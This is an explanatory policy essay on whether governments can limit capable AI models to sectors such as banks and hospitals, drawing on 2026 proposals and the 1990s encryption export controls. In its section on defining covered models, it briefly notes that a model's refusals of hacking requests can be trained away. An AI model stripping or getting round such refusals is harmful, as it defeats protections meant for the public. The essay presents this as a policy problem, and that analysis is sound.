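# Can governments enforce sector-based restrictions on who may use capable AI models?

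## What a sector-based restriction is and who has proposed one

A sector-based restriction lets only people or organisations in named sectors use a technology. Applied to artificial intelligence, it might reserve capable models for banks, hospitals and power grid operators, and exclude everyone else, including hobbyists and most ordinary firms. Capable models are those near the best available at the time, which would be restricted because of their abilities in fields such as hacking or biology. The case for such a rule starts with the fact that the same ability can be used for good or harm. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a bank's software helps the bank's engineers repair it and helps a thief exploit it.

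In 2026 the idea moved from discussion papers into practice. In April the US company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with serious hacking abilities, and gave it first to selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June the US government used export controls to remove Anthropic's most advanced models from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. By July the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). In August it reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such models but kept the text private, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers. This is one of several gaps that Conner (2026) identified in *The Many Open Questions*.

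### Builders, uses and users

A law about AI can regulate the people who build a model, what people do with it, or who may have it. People often fail to distinguish these in debates, although they require different kinds of enforcement.

A sector-based restriction limits who may use a capable AI model according to the sector they work in, whatever they intend to do with it. It differs from rules on builders, which decide who may train a powerful model and under what conditions, and from rules on uses, which set requirements for particular applications without restricting the model itself. The European Union's AI Act sets such requirements for "high-risk" uses, including software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. Under a rule on uses, a bank has to document and test its credit-scoring system, while a bakery can use the same underlying model to plan its orders. Under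 a sector-based restriction that permits finance but not food retail, the bank can use the model and the bakery cannot.

Sector-based restrictions are the least developed of these rules. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reviewed leading companies' safety frameworks and regulators' thresholds, and found that they specify what a developer must do as capability rises but include very little about who may then obtain the capability. Political support may also be thin. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the data scientist Ben Lorica (2026) surveyed the proposals in circulation before the US midterm elections and doubted that blanket limits on which customers AI companies can serve would gain much traction. He was discussing bans on supplying particular customers, such as the military. A sector-based restriction goes much further, because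 it excludes every category of customer except the few it names.

### The proposals

Toh and Jain's own scheme comes closest to a full sector-based restriction. It sorts models into three tiers to make access proportional to capability and risk. Small teaching models stay open to everyone, including anonymous users. Models for research and business have registration and identity requirements that get stricter as the models become more capable. The top tier, for systems at or near the frontier, is open only to vetted organisations, and the provider logs their use and can cut them off. Toh and Jain give defence, aviation, finance and critical infrastructure as examples of top-tier settings, but access depends on "legitimate need", which a firm in any industry could try to show. Regulating bodies, such as national AI safety institutes or an international standards body, would run the tiers,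 because developers who grade themselves face no independent check. Toh and Jain's best argument is that a provider that knows its users and keeps control of the model can still step in when something goes wrong.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, proposes three licences in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, its brief for US lawmakers. Developers who want to build a product on an already licensed model would need an "application licence". They would have to declare the purposes and sectors the model will serve, and they would still need any approvals those sectors require. An application that closely resembles one already licensed, with no significant gain in capability, would get automatic approval. The other two licences cover training a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that computer chips perform, and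 running cloud services or data centres above a certain speed.

The system's stated aim is to keep dangerous AI development under control while the public benefits from more specialised tools. A footnote gives the strongest reason for the sector declaration. Some members of Congress prefer to regulate AI sector by sector, but a general-purpose model could easily escape that approach, because a company could win approval for one narrow use and then sell a model that does everything. The declaration would tie the model to each sector in which it operates. However, the duty falls on the application's developer, and the brief contains no check on users. A developer could truthfully declare "medicine" and still have customers who use the product to look for software flaws. The edition of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* for governments outside the United States omits the sector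 declaration.

Another proposal, an "AI driver's licence", would require individuals to pass a short course, perhaps five to twelve hours long, before using advanced AI systems. Companies offering those systems would have to check for the licence. An international standards body would set the syllabus, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would conduct audits and impose penalties. The aim is to reduce misuse and careless use. The strongest reason for the licence is that most AI law applies to developers, and a developer can follow every rule and still supply someone who does harm. However, the licence would restrict people by training, regardless of the sector they work in. Its advocates would also skip background checks, at least at first, to keep the scheme cheap and quick to introduce. The course might make careless users more careful, but it would do little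 to stop criminals, who could easily complete it.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) makes a case for favouring some users over others in cybersecurity. It proposes "differential access", a strategy in which AI developers shape who gets hacking-related abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The developer promotes wide access to low-risk abilities. It manages access to medium-risk ones, with stricter identity requirements and finer control over what each user can do. It denies access to the most dangerous ones by default and admits a select few users, in the extreme case only governments and the developer itself. One of the paper's example schemes gives early access to a large number of start-ups that protect critical infrastructure. At the other end of the range, very few people operate a system, perhaps under government control, that tests other organisations' defences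 by simulating an attack from a hostile state.

The strongest reason for defenders-first access is that withholding the ability from everybody would leave defenders without tools that attackers will probably get anyway. Attackers can use downloadable models that trail the frontier slightly, steal a better one, or build their own if they have a state behind them. The paper accepts that restrictions cannot fully keep adversaries out, so its goal is to give defenders a head start. It also shows why an organisation's sector is a poor guide on its own, since the developer has to ask both how critical the organisation is and whether it can handle the tool securely. A small hospital, for example, is critical but may have nobody on its staff who could safely run an AI system that finds ways to break into networks.

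The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the broader alternative and mainly regulates builders. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would permanently ban building or deploying either kind. It would also stop work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs,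 according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The sponsors aim to prevent a system that people cannot control. Sanders told Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that he worries about a machine smarter than people that "could act independently of human control". If the danger lies in the system itself, no sector-based restriction can remove it, because a bank that follows every rule would still be running the same system.

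The bill's breadth is also its main weakness. It bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Del Schlangen pointed out, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), that the sponsors describe current models as able to automate such research. If that description is right, the bill already covers products on sale. Because it bans possession, it would also bar everyone from using a covered system.

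In September, the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that it was gaining momentum after the November midterms, though it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would back it.

### Why files are harder to license than medicines

Licensed access has a long record, and it works tolerably well for some dangerous goods. When a pharmacist fills a doctor's prescription, the tablets leave the pharmacy's stock, so an inspector can compare what came in with what went out. In the United States, laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government and keep inventories, and the FBI vets the staff who handle them. Pathogens fit this model less neatly because they multiply, but growing them takes a laboratory and trained people.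 These systems leak, and some prescription painkillers reach people without a prescription, but each leak moves a finite quantity that eventually runs out.

A trained AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Copying the file costs almost nothing, so a single leak can make it available worldwide indefinitely. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre contrasts software, which spreads easily across borders, with the specialised chips that run AI, which are scarce, expensive and countable, rather like enriched uranium. The US government faced the same difficulty with software in the 1990s, when it tried to restrict exports of encryption software while making exceptions for users such as banks.

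Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the US agency that licenses the airwaves, from 2013 to 2017, compared unlicensed AI to pirate radio in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). He described a licence as "an act of exclusion" and recalled a pirate station that the agency shut down, which used a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He argued that downloadable models make "pirate AI" possible, just as cheap equipment made pirate radio possible. If anything, the comparison understates how hard enforcement would be, because the agency can use vehicles with direction-finding equipment to trace a pirate station's broadcasts, while a model running on a private computer transmits no signal to trace.

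Much therefore depends on where the weights are. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and customers send it questions over the internet. The provider can see what they ask, limit how much they use, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, and the provider has none of these powers over downloaded copies. Hosted models can be controlled somewhat as medicines are, because customers must go through a supplier who can refuse them. A sector-based restriction has a real chance of working only while capable models are hosted.

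### What such a rule has to do

Whatever its wording, a sector-based restriction has to accomplish five tasks.

1. Define the models. ControlAI and the Sanders–Casar bill both draw a line at 10^25 operations of training. Toh and Jain warn that the link between training compute and ability drifts as methods improve, so a fixed number goes stale.
2. Define the sectors. Someone must decide whether "finance" includes a two-person payments start-up, and whether a hospital's outside software contractor counts as medicine.
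3. Check the user. The provider needs to know that a customer belongs to a permitted sector, and that the person using the account today is the customer it approved.
4. Stop the ability from spreading. A thief may take the weights, a permitted customer may resell access, or a rival may train its own model on the restricted model's answers. A foreign company may simply publish something as good.
5. Detect and punish breaches. Penalties are easy to write down. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their own summary of the bill, proposed up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Neither deters anyone who expects never to be found.

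Success at one task does not make up for failure at another. For example, even flawless identity checks achieve little if anyone can download an equivalent model.

A lever is any legal or technical means a government can use for these tasks, such as a licensing law or a lock built into a chip. The test of a lever is whom it excluded, for how long, how much it burdened permitted users, and how people evaded it. A lever worked if it kept out most of the users it was meant to exclude for long enough to serve its stated aim, and the burden on permitted users was tolerable.

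Whether a restriction succeeds depends heavily on its aim. Excluding outsiders for six months could be a success if the rule is meant to give software companies time to repair flaws before attackers find them, but a failure if it is meant to keep the means of making a biological weapon out of private hands. A rule can also keep every outsider away and still do harm if the hospitals it favours wait months for approval or settle for a weaker tool. How customers evade a rule determines what a government could do next. Better checks may catch a customer who lies about its sector, but they have no effect on one who downloads a foreign model instead.

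## Encryption controls and their exceptions for banks, hospitals and merchants

In the 1990s the US government imposed something close to a sector-based restriction on software. It treated strong encryption as a dangerous export, and from 1997 to 1999 it allowed sales abroad to banks, then to insurers, hospitals and online merchants, while most other foreign customers could get only weaker versions. The comparison with capable AI models is loose in one respect, because the rules covered only exports and Americans at home could use any encryption. Otherwise officials faced much the same tasks, such as defining a bank and preventing copies from spreading.

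### Why the length of a key matters

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a secret string of bits (zeros and ones). If the cipher has no other weakness, an eavesdropper without the key can only try keys one after another, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 2^56, about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's civilian cipher since the 1970s, used 56-bit keys. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38.

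In January 1997 RSA Data Security offered prizes for finding encryption keys of various lengths. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found the 40-bit key in under three and a half hours. Goldberg (1997) reports in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* that he tested 100 billion keys an hour on about 250 idle university machines. At that rate, testing every 40-bit key would take eleven hours, so he was slightly lucky to find the right one a third of the way through. Testing every 56-bit key at the same speed would have taken 82 years.

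Other people had more machines. Clayton, in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, collected the results of the public searches, including these:

| Search | Key | Time taken | Average keys per second | Share of keys tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg, January 1997 | 40-bit | 3.5 hours | 28 million | about a third |
| Volunteers' computers, spring 1997 | 56-bit DES | about 90 days | 4.8 billion | 52% |
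| Volunteers' computers, early 1998 | 56-bit DES | 39 days | 19 billion | 88% |
| One purpose-built machine, July 1998 | 56-bit DES | 56 hours | 89 billion | 25% |
| That machine plus volunteers, January 1999 | 56-bit DES | 22 hours | 199 billion | 22% |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built the 1998 machine with two firms for under $250,000. According to Rambus, it had six cabinets holding 29 boards, each with 64 custom chips.

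At the January 1999 speed, trying every 40-bit key takes five and a half seconds, and trying every 56-bit key takes a little over four days. Trying every 128-bit key takes about 5 × 10^19 years, about four billion times the age of the universe. Even if faster chips doubled search speed every 18 months, it would be 108 years before a 128-bit search took four days.

Given these numbers, officials had no good key length to set as the limit. They wanted one that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, could break but that still protected honest users from everyone else. By 1997 a 40-bit key offered little protection against a student with access to a room of computers, and by 1998 a non-profit group could break a 56-bit key.

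### The munitions list and the Clipper chip

Until the end of 1996 the State Department licensed encryption exports under its arms-trafficking rules, because encryption was on the US Munitions List alongside missiles and tanks. In 1992 the software industry and the government agreed on an exception that gave quick approval to mass-market programs with keys of 40 bits or fewer. Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web, therefore published one edition with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for the rest of the world.

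In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a different bargain, in which people could have strong encryption if the government kept a way in. Its Clipper chip, meant for telephones, used an 80-bit cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two federal agencies each stored half of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow. At the start of a call the chip sent a 128-bit block containing its serial number, a 16-bit checksum and the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with legal authority to tap the line would read the serial number, collect the two halves, rebuild the permanent key and use it to recover the key for the call. To stop people from leaving the block out, the chip at the other end would not work unless it received a block with a valid checksum.

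Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found in 1994 that the checksum was too short. Its 16 bits allowed only 65,536 values, so a user could feed random blocks to a chip until one passed by chance. The two parties could then communicate under the strong cipher while police recovered only nonsense from the block. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze put the average time at around 40 minutes on the hardware he tested. The trick did not expose the cipher itself, and the delay made it better suited to e-mail and stored files than to phone calls.

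Weak demand hurt Clipper more than Blaze's findings did. AT&T sold few of its Clipper telephone devices outside the government. Private buyers could get encryption that didn't give the federal government a spare key, and foreign buyers had even less reason to want a Clipper device.

The administration kept the idea and renamed it "key recovery", with companies or other approved agents holding the spare keys. On 30 December 1996 it moved all non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Export Administration is now the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) set out the new terms. Companies could export 40-bit mass-market programs after a one-time review, which might take seven days. They could export products with key recovery at any key length.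 For two years they could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they filed a plan to build or sell products that had it. To keep that permission, they had to show progress against the plan's milestones every six months.

Forty companies had filed plans in response to the offer by the time of the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption*, a chapter of its annual report covering 1997. Officials had approved 32 of the plans and rejected none, but only eight companies had submitted a key-recovery product for review. Companies told the department that nobody was asking for the feature. The government dropped the plans at the end of 1998, and Bureau of Industry and Security officials later abolished the whole key-recovery category as obsolete.

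### Relief by sector

Banks received the first exception in May 1997, when the Commerce Department announced that it would allow exports of home-banking software with keys of any length and without key recovery. The official reason was that banks already had explicit legal duties and had consistently handed over transaction records when police made an authorised request, so the government could still get the information it needed. An AI rule that favoured banks could rest on similar grounds, since examiners already inspect them, but the argument is weaker for a sector with no such supervisor.

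The first approvals went to individual companies. Microsoft (1997) received a licence on 10 June to provide 128-bit encryption between banks and their customers worldwide, and Netscape (1997) announced a similar approval two weeks later. VeriSign, which sells the digital certificates that identify websites, got a licence in July after the NSA and the FBI reviewed the plan, according to AP-Dow Jones' *VeriSign Gets Commerce Dept OK For Issuance Of 128-Bit IDs* (1997).

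On 22 September 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) turned these approvals into a general rule. After one technical review of a product, a company could export it to any bank or financial institution in the listed countries. The bureau's annual report counted 45 countries, but the list in the Federal Register names 44. It includes Anguilla, Monaco and the Seychelles but omits South Korea, India, Israel and Mexico. Banks in unlisted countries could still get strong encryption under a licence, except in seven states, including Iran and North Korea. Officials estimated that the change covered the world's 100 largest banks and almost 70% of its financial institutions.

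The next rule took effect on 31 December 1998. It added insurers to the definition of a financial institution and created two more categories. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) had to define who belonged to each.

| Sector | Who counted | Who did not | Permitted use | Customers' names reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Banks, brokers, card issuers, insurers | Institutions in the seven barred states | Financial business, including messages between an institution and its customers | No |
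| Health | Any body whose main purpose is health services, including health insurers and civilian agencies | Foreign drug and biochemical manufacturers, foreign military medical bodies | Medical transactions | Twice a year |
| Online merchants | Anyone regularly engaged in lawful commerce who trades electronically | Foreign governments, makers of goods on the munitions list | Buying and selling goods and software | Twice a year |

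The rule was carefully drafted in places. A conglomerate that made weapons in one division could still qualify through another if that division had its own management structure, accounts and facilities. The rule also excluded drug makers, presumably as a precaution against chemical and biological weapons, though it gave no reason.

The merchant category was the weakest restriction on who could use strong encryption, because its definition covered nearly any business with a website that took orders. In practice, the rule limited how merchants used the software. A merchant could take orders with 128-bit encryption but could not use the same product for general messaging or joint engineering work. Companies seeking approval were asked to explain how their product would prevent customers from communicating with each other using encryption above 56 bits. But the reports that exporters filed twice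 a year contained only names, addresses, countries and authorisation numbers, so officials could not tell from them how a merchant was using the software.

On 14 January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) replaced the sector reliefs with a general permission, just over a year after the health and merchant categories began. The rule allowed exports of any key length to any non-government user outside the seven barred states after a technical review, and it deleted the country list. Exporters still needed a licence to sell many products to foreign governments. By then the administration was under pressure from industry, Congress, lawsuits by Daniel Bernstein, Philip Karn and Peter Junger over publishing encryption code, and a 1999 survey that counted hundreds of foreign products.

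### How Server-Gated Cryptography worked

Permission for banks to use strong encryption was of little use unless their customers' ordinary browsers supported it too. Microsoft addressed this with Server-Gated Cryptography, and Netscape did so with International Step-Up. Both put strong encryption in every export browser but kept it switched off until the browser connected to an approved website.

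1. The browser maker shipped the 128-bit code worldwide, disabled by default.
2. An approved bank bought a special certificate. A certificate is a signed file in which a certificate authority, such as VeriSign, vouches that a website belongs to its named owner. According to InternetNews' *VeriSign To Expand Sale of 128-Bit Certificates*, VeriSign checked that the company existed, that it had the right to its web address, and that the government had cleared it for strong encryption.
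3. A customer visited the bank's site. The browser opened an ordinary weak connection and received the certificate.
4. The browser looked for a marker in the certificate showing that the site qualified, and checked that the certificate came from an authority whose credentials the browser maker had built in.
5. If both checks passed, the browser began a second handshake inside the first connection, as NetIQ's *Using Step-Up Cryptography* explains, and the two sides switched to 128 bits. If either failed, the session stayed weak, generally at 40 bits.

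This was easy to enforce because one or two companies checked the organisations, and nobody had to vet millions of bank customers. NetIQ names only VeriSign and Thawte as issuers. Steve Cook, an employee of the software firm C2Net, wrote in *VeriSign OK'd for strong-crypto exports* (1999) that VeriSign charged $895 a year for the special certificate and $349 for a normal one. It could charge more because a rival would have had to persuade every visitor to install its credentials by hand. Because the certificates expired every year, Cook warned that companies relying on them were exposed to any later change in the rules.

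As long as people around the world used American browsers, the US government had some control over foreign web servers too. C2Net's web server, Stronghold, was made outside the United States and needed no US permission to be sold abroad. But sites running it could not get VeriSign's special certificates until C2Net obtained a US licence as well.

The scheme took a while to start. When Microsoft released the software in September 1997, it said that more than 20 banks would use it, including Wells Fargo and banks in Mexico, Ecuador and South Africa (Microsoft, 1997). VeriSign was still preparing to issue the certificates.

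### Fortify and foreign software

The strong encryption code was already on the customer's computer, so anyone able to alter the browser could use it without a certificate. Farrell McKay, a programmer with an Australian e-mail address, published a free program called Fortify that did this. McKay (1997) explained in *Fortify for Netscape* that Netscape's cipher functions had no built-in limit on key length. The export edition generated 40 secret bits and filled the rest of the key with bits that it sent unencrypted. Fortify changed the program file in a few places so that the browser generated 128 secret bits instead.

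The program took about a minute to run. It checked the size and digital fingerprint of the user's copy of Netscape, offered to keep a backup, and made changes that it could later undo. A patched browser used 128-bit encryption with any full-strength server in the world, "No questions asked". The program was in circulation about as early as the approval scheme it bypassed. McKay's notes date from 14 October 1997, four months after the bank licences, and he had not yet heard of any bank receiving the special approval for Netscape's newer browser.

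Businesses that did not want to patch browsers could buy encryption software abroad. The German firm Brokat sold banks a small Java program that loaded with the bank's web page and encrypted the session at 128 bits, even if the browser's own encryption was weaker. In May 1997 Sun Microsystems, a large American computer maker, said it had licensed a 128-bit product from Elvis+, a Moscow company, and would resell it worldwide without asking the Commerce Department for approval. The department was reportedly looking closely at the deal, according to American Banker's *Why Banks Should Care About the Crypto Wars Erupting in Washington*.

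### PGP and the printed book

Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, had shown by then how hard it was to recall a program that anyone could copy. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote it to encrypt e-mail with 128-bit keys and released it free in June 1991. Others put it on internet sites in the United States, and it soon spread abroad. The Customs Service opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann for exporting munitions without a licence. The investigation ended without charges in January 1996, by which time PGP had become the usual way to encrypt e-mail around the world.

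Under the 1996 rule, exporting encryption source code on a disk needed a licence, but exporting the same code in a printed book did not. Officials reserved the right to control printed code that a machine could scan. In 1997 Zimmermann's company used the exemption to ship the source code of PGP 5.0 legally to Europe as a set of books, more than 6,000 pages in all. Volunteers led by Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian, scanned the pages, corrected the errors and released an international edition. The work took over a thousand hours, but they only had to do it once to make the program available to everyone outside the United States.

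The weights of a large AI model would fill far more paper than PGP's source code did, so people are unlikely to mail them as a book when carrying them on a hard drive is much easier.

### FREAK and Logjam

A secure web connection uses a secret key to scramble the data and a longer key to agree on that secret key. The export rules limited the longer key to 512 bits in exported products. Software makers built the weak options into the standard protocol for secure web connections, and many server operators left them on to support old browsers long after the rules had ended.

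In March 2015 researchers in France and at Microsoft disclosed an attack known as FREAK. An attacker who could sit between a browser and a website altered the browser's opening message to request the export-grade option, and the server replied with a 512-bit key. Because of a bug, several browsers, including Apple's Safari, accepted the weak key although they had not requested it. The attacker then had to factor a 512-bit number. By Clayton's figures, that took over seven months in 1999, with 292 machines and a supercomputer for the last stage. By 2015 it took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Scans at the University of Michigan found that 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still offered the weak option, as did 12.2% of the million most popular domains.

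Logjam followed in May. It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so even a browser that behaved correctly could be attacked. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that 8.4% of the million most popular domains were vulnerable. Most of those servers shared one 512-bit number, so an attacker who spent a week on preparatory work against that number could then break each connection in about a minute.

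These figures count vulnerable sites, and there is little public evidence that criminals attacked them on a large scale. Engineers also bear some of the blame for keeping an obsolete setting for fifteen years. But the setting existed only because of the export rules, and in 2015 it endangered Americans, whom those rules had never restricted.

### The government's case

Officials argued that the controls limited how widely and how soon people would use strong encryption. They rarely claimed that the controls kept it from everyone. The bureau's annual reports warned that terrorists and drug smugglers could hide their messages, and that the spread of encryption would make it harder for the government to get information it needed. Louis Freeh, then director of the FBI, told Congress in 1997 that widespread use of unrecoverable encryption would devastate the fight against crime and terrorism.

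They also disputed the claim that foreigners could buy comparable encryption elsewhere. A 1995 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found claims of widespread foreign supply inaccurate. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption*, covering 1998, counted 656 foreign products from 29 countries against 963 American ones, but argued that American encryption was generally better and that the United States still dominated the software market. Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, had also agreed to control encryption.

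The best evidence for delay comes from VeriSign, which profited from the rules. When it won approval to sell to more sectors, it said that virtually all browsers outside the United States were export versions, according to American Banker's *Verisign gets go ahead on ID certificate sales*. Fortify had been free for more than a year by then, but most people abroad had evidently never heard of it or could not be bothered to use it. Their traffic stayed weakly encrypted unless they were visiting an approved site. This suggests officials were right about defaults, since a control on a mass-market product can hold back millions of people who never try to get round it.

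It is much harder to tell whether the delay helped catch anyone. In 1996, a National Research Council committee, most of whose members had security clearances, recommended that the government progressively relax the export controls but not abolish them. In 2000, the first year for which the federal courts' wiretap report covered encryption, police encountered it in 22 of roughly 1,200 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the plain text. Supporters could see this as proof that the controls had bought time, and critics as proof that there had been little to fear. The figures cannot settle the matter because they come from domestic wiretaps, where the export rules never applied directly.

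The government published no count of messages that it could read because of the controls. President Clinton's 1996 order exempted encryption from the usual rule that officials must consider whether foreign firms sell the same product, on the grounds that the facts were classified. The bureau concluded that the controls achieved their purpose of stopping encryption exports that would be contrary to US interests, but this is close to circular because it amounts to saying that the controls were in force.

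### Did the controls hold?

The controls mostly excluded people who used whatever browser came with their computer, including Americans. VeriSign put the share of export browsers inside the United States at more than 75%, although any American could lawfully use the strong edition. The weak export edition was probably easier to obtain, because a site offering the strong one for download had to check that each requesting computer was in the United States or Canada and get the user to acknowledge the export rules. People with a reason to hide, the controls' main targets, could use PGP from 1991 and Fortify from 1997, so the controls failed if their aim was to keep strong encryption from terrorists and smugglers.

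In the default settings of ordinary software, the controls held for about seven and a half years, from the 40-bit agreement in 1992 to January 2000. If the aim was only to keep most foreign traffic easy to read for some years, they worked for a while. But by then others could also easily read a message with a 40-bit key.

The controls burdened permitted users even though the licensing office denied few applications. In fiscal year 1998 it received 1,753 applications, approved 1,575, returned 165 without action and denied 13. These figures leave out companies that never applied and the time applicants spent waiting. The 1996 rule told exporters to allow 40 days, and companies complained that the Commerce Department was slower than the State Department had been. Foreign competitors used the American controls as a selling point. Banks paid more than twice the normal price for a certificate,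 and millions of customers had weak encryption on every site that had not bought one. The controls also made repairs necessary in 2015.

People got round the controls by patching the browser, buying encryption products from Germany or Russia, or carrying the code out on paper. Better checks on banks would have stopped none of this, because none of it involved pretending to be a bank. Server-Gated Cryptography identified approved organisations reasonably well, but it failed because the strong code was already on everyone else's disk. The provider of a hosted AI model can avoid this problem because its customers never receive the weights. Customers can still lie about who they are, though, and the provider needs a definition of "bank" or "hospital" that is harder to stretch than the 1998 definition of a merchant.

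## Deciding which models and which users are covered

In the 1990s, officials could find an encryption product's key length in its specification, and anyone who disagreed could check. AI models have no such number, so a government that wants to reserve capable models for certain sectors must base its rule on some other property. It must also define which organizations count as banks, hospitals or power companies.

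### Drawing a line around capable models

Legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model's weights, to decide which models to cover. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26. A good AI chip from 2023 does roughly 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, one such chip would take about 317 years to reach 10^25. Ten thousand of them would take under twelve days to reach 10^25 and about 116 days to reach 10^26.

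A developer knows this figure before training starts, so nobody has to test the finished model to find out whether the rule applies. But two models trained with the same number of operations can differ a lot in ability, depending on the data and methods behind them. The link between operations and ability also weakens over time, as Toh and Jain warned. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the operations needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 3 × 10^25 operations today is well over the European threshold, but in two years someone could build an equally able one with 0.75 × 10^25 and fall under it. Meanwhile, companies with growing budgets would exceed the threshold with models that nobody finds alarming any more. Raising the threshold would exempt those models, but also more of the capable models trained with fewer operations.

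Falling prices also change the effect of a fixed threshold over time. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000,000 in model fees when a restriction takes effect, such as a thorough search of a large program for security flaws, would cost about $77,000 after one year, $5,900 after two and $455 after three. The price alone would exclude most outsiders at first, but after three years almost anyone could pay, and only the rule would keep them out. The rate may not last, and a benchmark is only a stand-in for a real job. The estimate also covers the price of using models, not of training them, so it doesn't show how soon a small group could build one.

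Defining covered models by their test scores tracks the abilities that people fear more closely. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, a bill from July 2026, would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security, economic security or public health. A board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency, would write the tests and revise them periodically. Developers would have to give the NSA access at least 21 days before release, though they would not need its approval. The phrase "could be modified" matters because a developer can train a model to refuse hacking requests and someone else can train the refusals away. It also makes the category hard to limit, because a determined engineer can modify almost any strong model. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement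 to Mandatory Access* (2026) found no process in the bill for settling disagreements over test results.

Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, said in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that companies could "game" the benchmarks on which regulation depends. If regulators publish the test, a developer can tune a model to score just below the threshold, but if they keep it secret, developers can't tell whether a new model is covered until an official tells them. A test of hacking ability would also miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at biology.

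The remaining option is to let an official decide. Officials can act within days and respond to dangers that nobody has written a test for. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision entirely arbitrary because it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. A Biden-era rule would have given model weights their own category on the export-control list, but BIS rescinded it in May 2025, according to a Harvard Law Review essay.

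Whichever method it uses, a government also has to choose between a fixed threshold and one that rises as the best models improve. A "frontier" model is usually defined relative to others, as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. Under a relative threshold, a model stops being restricted when better ones appear, even though it is as good at hacking as before. That suits a rule meant only to allow time for software repairs, but not one meant to keep biological weapons out of private hands.

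### What counts as a sector

The US government has long listed sixteen critical infrastructure sectors. They include commercial facilities, which covers hotels and shopping centres, and food and agriculture, which covers restaurants. A restriction that limited access to businesses in these sectors might well admit a bakery, and would exclude surprisingly few businesses.

A shorter list would exclude people whom the favoured sectors need. Industry codes classify a business by its main activity, so a company that maintains a hospital's patient records system is a software company. If the rule excludes that company, the hospital may use the model but the company may not use it to repair the hospital's software. If the rule covers anyone who supplies a hospital, almost any software firm can qualify by taking on a hospital as a customer.

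Universities are hard to assign to one sector because a single institution may run a teaching hospital, a research reactor and courses for thousands of students. Large companies pose a similar problem. Amazon, for example, sells groceries, runs a pharmacy and rents out computers on which banks run their own systems. Judging each division separately, as the 1998 encryption rules did with weapons makers, works badly for cybersecurity because one team often protects the whole company.

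Some of the people who most need a model that finds software flaws don't belong to any sector. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that a small group of volunteers maintained and companies around the world had built into their products. A rule that gave banks access to such a model but excluded those volunteers would have let thousands of banks find the flaw while denying the model to the people who could fix it for everyone.

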